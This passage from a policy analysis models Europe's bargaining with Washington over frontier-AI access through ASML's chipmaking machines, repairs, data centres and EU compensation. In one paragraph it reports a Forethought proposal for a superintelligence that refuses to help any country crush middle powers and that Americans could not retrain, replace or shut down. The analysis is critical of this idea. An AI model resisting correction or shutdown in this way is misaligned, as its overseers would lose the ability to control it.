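| Embargo, no access | −100 | −90 | −50 |
| Embargo, then access | −120 | −30 | +10 |

Both sides would be better off with a deal than with an embargo. Under a deal, Washington would lose 20 and Europe would gain 60, whereas an embargo would set Washington back 100 and Europe 90. But even an embargo that was certain to win Europe the 60 would leave it 30 worse off than doing nothing. Washington can see this, so it can refuse a deal and expect Europe to back down, much as American officials discounted Dutch retaliation in the talks of 2022–24.

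If retaliation costs only 10, the embargo costs Europe 50 and wins it 60. Europe now gains by carrying out the threat, so Washington should believe it and grant access before the embargo starts. The margin is thin, however. If $q$ is the probability that the embargo succeeds, Europe gains on average only when

$$q \times 60 > 50$$

which means that $q$ has to be above 83%.

Doubling the embargo's harm to the United States from 100 to 200 would not make Europe's threat believable, because Europe would still lose 90 to gain 60 by carrying it out. Europe would do better to limit the harm retaliation can do to it, for instance by having other AI suppliers ready or acting with Japan and South Korea. It might also carry out one threat, even at a net loss, to make later ones believable, but ASML's customers would look for a replacement in the meantime.

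Europe can avoid this difficulty by offering something useful instead of making a threat. Suppose that providing ASML's records and reliable Dutch enforcement brings the United States a benefit of 30 and Europe a loss of 10. If Europe trades them for access, the United States gains 10 overall and Europe gains 50, and the deal doesn't depend on anyone believing that Europe would impose an embargo. This works only if Washington wants an enforceable agreement, because a government determined to win the AI race would put little value on better inspections.

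### Forethought's plan to turn to China

Forethought, a British research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a deal it calls "chips for frontier access". Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep the United States supplied with chips. In return, the United States would give them access to its best models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. The premise is that the United States cannot be sure of beating China without these countries.

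If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today, but sees China as the only other source of frontier AI. It argues that without a credible alternative, Europe can only hope that Washington stays generous.

If Europe sold to China instead of imposing an embargo, ASML would still have a customer, and in the example above Europe's lost sales might fall from 40 to 10. But Washington would probably retaliate more harshly against an ally that supplied its main rival than against one that only stopped shipping. If the losses from retaliation rose from 50 to 80, Europe's total loss would still be 90, and the threat would be no more credible.

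Washington could also stop most of the sales by withholding light sources, leaving Europe with only its finished EUV machines and older DUV machines to sell. China has less to offer than the proposal assumes, since anyone can already download many of its best AI models for free.

For an AI restraint agreement, the threat is close to self-defeating. If China were subject to a common ceiling, extra machines would help it break the ceiling, and if there were no agreement, they would speed up the race. Forethought mainly wants to keep middle powers from becoming powerless. It also wants them to demand a pause if the United States seems about to dominate the world, but expects that Washington may refuse.

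### Why might either side break its promise later?

Suppose Washington grants access in 2027 and Europe delivers machines for five years in return. By 2032 the fabs have the machines, and Washington has less to lose by cutting Europe off. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain if they kept the bargain, but one will later be better off breaking it, and the other knows this from the start.

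In another invented example, access costs the United States 20 every year. Losing European supplies would cost it 100 in the first year, and that loss falls by 30% a year as American companies stockpile parts and find substitutes. Washington has a reason to keep its promise in year $t$ as long as

$$100 \times 0.7^{\,t-1} > 20$$

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
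| Loss to the United States if supplies stop | 100 | 70 | 49 | 34 | 24 | 17 |
| Cost of granting access | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Europe can rely on the promise for only five years. It can foresee this and may use its leverage early. The political scientist James Fearon used the same logic in 1995 to explain why a declining state may start a war that both sides could have avoided by settling. The declining state expects its rival to grow stronger, and the rival cannot convincingly promise restraint later.

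AI could weaken Europe's bargaining position faster than a stock of lithography machines would. Forethought worries that once the United States has superintelligence, it could dominate the world without its allies' support and would then have no reason to keep its promises. Middle powers therefore lose leverage the longer they wait.

A working restraint agreement would ease this problem, because a ceiling keeps the holders from pulling far ahead, but the problem would return when they lifted the ceiling. If Europe had access but no vote, the United States and China could agree to raise the ceiling for themselves and stop sharing the new models. The vote ranks second because it protects Europe's other rights, even though it gives European companies nothing to use.

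Washington has doubts too, because Europe could accept access, build its economy around it, and then threaten to halt repairs again whenever it wanted more. Congress would be more likely to accept a deal that also binds Europe.

### Staged deliveries and repairs

At its planned output for 2027, ASML would deliver about seven EUV machines a month. If the Dutch government issued licences monthly and Washington broke its promise, Europe would have delivered at most a few weeks' worth of machines without getting anything in return. But withholding seven machines is a weak penalty because it would take a long time to affect chip output. It would also mostly hurt the Taiwanese and South Korean companies that buy the machines, even though Washington had broken the promise.

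Staged deliveries also need to have no set end. If both sides know which delivery is the last, Washington has nothing more to gain from Europe once it arrives.

Repairs fit the problem better because fabs always need them. Each machine ASML delivers will need parts for decades, so this leverage grows with every sale as long as nobody else learns to make the parts. A repair contract could run for three months at a time and lapse automatically if American access stopped. Like treaty enforcement, this would require limits on stockpiling and a legal power to withdraw engineers.

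### Would data centres in Europe help?

Several writers want Europe to host more of the computing capacity that American developers need. Shamir notes that Anthropic tightened customers' usage limits in March 2026 because it lacked capacity, and by May was paying a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for more. A company that depends on European data centres and customers has reason to oppose restrictions on Europe. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute would write access into contracts linked to data-centre investment and back them with credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

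The buildings would also give Europe something to withhold. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports a remark by Daan Juijn, one of the people behind the Europe 2031 scenario, that Europe could in the worst case cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only those on its own soil. If Europe hosted 15% of the world's AI capacity, cutting the power would remove more computing in a day than the 10% that the two-year embargo in the earlier example had removed by its end. Restoring the power would also be much easier than rebuilding a delayed supply of machines.

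None of this would keep the models running if Washington cut them off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that hosting data centres may help in negotiations but would not prevent Washington from switching off American services. It cites Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. A reader of Shamir's article made the same point about the June order, which bound Anthropic as an American company wherever its servers were. Europe could retaliate by disabling the servers, but its own hospitals and companies would lose the use of them too.

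A copy of each model in a sealed European data centre would be a stronger safeguard. Europeans could run the copy if Washington broke its promise, although it would soon be out of date if the ceiling rose. American officials would object that spies might steal the copy, and they could block the transfer under the export law they used in June.

### Joint institutions and more drastic safeguards

Chatham House suggests bilateral agreements that spell out each side's duties and access guarantees, and the conditions for suspending them. A determined president could still break such an agreement, but would find it harder to pass off the breach as a misunderstanding. The Dutch minister could also cite the breach when refusing a licence.

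A joint institution could go further by making Europe's consent part of the procedure. The treaty could require a European vote before the ceiling is raised, and it could have European and American officials jointly run the body that keeps the register of chips. The Dutch veto in Urenco has survived for more than half a century on a similar basis. But that veto applies to a shared business, whereas American companies would own the models and most of the chips. If Washington ignored a European vote, Europe would still have to fall back on withholding repairs.

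Forethought considers two drastic remedies for a later stage, one of which would let the allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. That would give the United States a strong reason to keep its promise, but a nuclear power would have to accept a standing threat to its most valuable industry, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

The other remedy is to design superintelligence so that it refuses to help any country crush the middle powers. This would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain, replace or shut down the system. Forethought acknowledges that such a permanent transfer of power to AI might seem insane to them and would be very hard to verify. A restraint agreement could hardly rely on this remedy, since it is partly meant to prevent anyone from building such a system.

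### Europe 2031 and the seizure of ASML

Europe 2031, a scenario by Juijn and seven co-authors, imagines what happens if Europe secures none of these rights (*Summary*, 11 June 2026). In the story, Washington makes the Dutch stop selling older DUV machines to China in 2028. Other member states offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return. A year later, a shortage of computing power leads the United States to ration frontier AI by country. Most of Europe falls into the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its supply. The EU tries to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument but cannot get a qualified majority.

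Schaefer describes a scenario in which the American vice-president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany in 2031 and gives them a choice. They can hand over control of ASML or lose the American computing power their economies now run on. The EU gives in.

The rationing is the most plausible part. In a shortage of computing power, American cloud companies could sell Europe's share elsewhere, just as ASML can now resell a refused machine, so Washington could carry out its threat with little loss to those companies. Europe would therefore be most likely to lose access during a shortage, when it most needed the computing power.

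An outright seizure is less plausible. The United States would need ASML's Dutch engineers and Zeiss's German factory workers to keep working, and many of them might refuse. Washington can get most of what it wants more easily by extending American export law to ASML's machines, as the MATCH Act would.

Schaefer points out that the order against Anthropic came two days after the scenario's release, although the scenario had not expected the United States to block frontier models from Europe until 2029. However, member states gave the Dutch more support over DUV machines than the scenario predicted. Germany, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden joined France in backing the Dutch in November 2026, according to Alliancy. These governments have so far given up very little to provide that support. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on export controls and not impose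 them on each other, as reported in finanzen.at's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

The project recommends building far more computing capacity in Europe with American companies, in return for guaranteed access. It also recommends that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain.

The sharpest criticism comes from Frederike, who writes a newsletter on technology policy and argues that the scenario's plot undermines its recommendation. In the story, Washington cuts Europe's supply by a routine decision during a shortage, and she sees no reason a legal guarantee would have stopped it. In her view, a promise that Washington keeps only while it "costs Washington nothing" is no guarantee. She adds that the coalition partners would compete with Europe for the same scarce chips.

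By her calculation, hosting 15% of the world's AI capacity in 2031 would take 55 gigawatts of data centres, up from about 2 today. Running continuously, they would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. American cloud companies would also expect tax breaks and guaranteed power.

Frederike doubts that the best models will stay valuable enough to justify this. She cites an Epoch AI estimate that other models now catch up with the frontier in three to four months on average. If models become interchangeable, their price will fall and the profits will go to suppliers of scarce inputs, including ASML. Europe would then have traded something gaining value for something losing it. A vote on the limits would be a safer request, because its value does not depend on how far ahead the best model is.

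Other critics quoted by Schaefer object to the partnership with American companies. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, says it would give Europe "a false sense of security", and he would rather invest in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warns against copying the American approach because of its consequences for safety. Juijn replies that few European companies can build data centres on the necessary scale.

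### Who would compensate the Dutch?

The gains from access would go to the whole EU, while many of the losses would fall on one region of the Netherlands. In the bargaining example where retaliation costs 10, Europe's benefits are 60 and its total costs are 50, which leaves it 10 ahead. The Dutch economy is about 6% of the EU's, so the Dutch share of the benefits is about 4. If the Netherlands bears 30 of the costs, it loses 26 overall while the other members gain 36. They could pay the Dutch 26 and still be 10 better off, but without a payment the Dutch government would have no economic reason to act.

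President Macron has called for solidarity with a member state under economic pressure, according to *Mutarea SUA care ar lovi cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa îngrijorează* (Jucan, 2026). He did not offer the Netherlands money. Other member states also cannot help much by buying ASML's machines, since Europe's share of the company's system sales was zero in the first half of 2026, according to Alliancy. TSMC's planned fab in Dresden will make older generations of chips that do not need EUV.

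The EU has compensated members unequally before. After Brexit it set up a reserve of about €5 billion, and Ireland and the Netherlands received the largest shares because they had lost the most trade. The EU treaty allows financial help for a country in severe difficulty, but only if the cause is beyond that country's control. A Dutch decision to stop exports would not obviously qualify, so members would have to agree on a new fund before the embargo began. The Commission is already preparing a technological sovereignty fund, but IO+ describes it as a way to buy stakes in AI and chip companies, which would do little to replace lost exports.

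If EU members shared a loss of €20 billion in proportion to GDP, Germany would pay about €4.8 billion, France €3.2 billion and the Netherlands €1.2 billion. Germany would ask for a discount because Zeiss and Trumpf would lose orders too. It would be cheaper for the EU to buy the withheld machines and store them. ASML and its suppliers could keep working, and the EU would get most of its money back if it sold the machines once the dispute ended. It would take a loss if customers had found alternatives by then.

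Washington could try to break up such an arrangement by offering the Netherlands a separate deal. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* observes that the United States already prefers to deal directly with important European countries, starting with the Netherlands because of ASML, while the EU takes part only as a guest. If the Dutch accepted guaranteed access for themselves, they would receive their 4 units without risking an embargo, and the other members would get nothing. To prevent that, the others would have to offer the Dutch more than Washington did.

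Enforcing a treaty against one violator would need a much smaller fund, because while the present shortage lasts, ASML could sell the machines it withheld to other customers. The main losses would then come from retaliation, and they might not fall on the Netherlands. China's retaliation over Nexperia also threatened production at Volkswagen. A fund that insured every member against retaliation would be easier to justify in Germany than one that paid only the Dutch.
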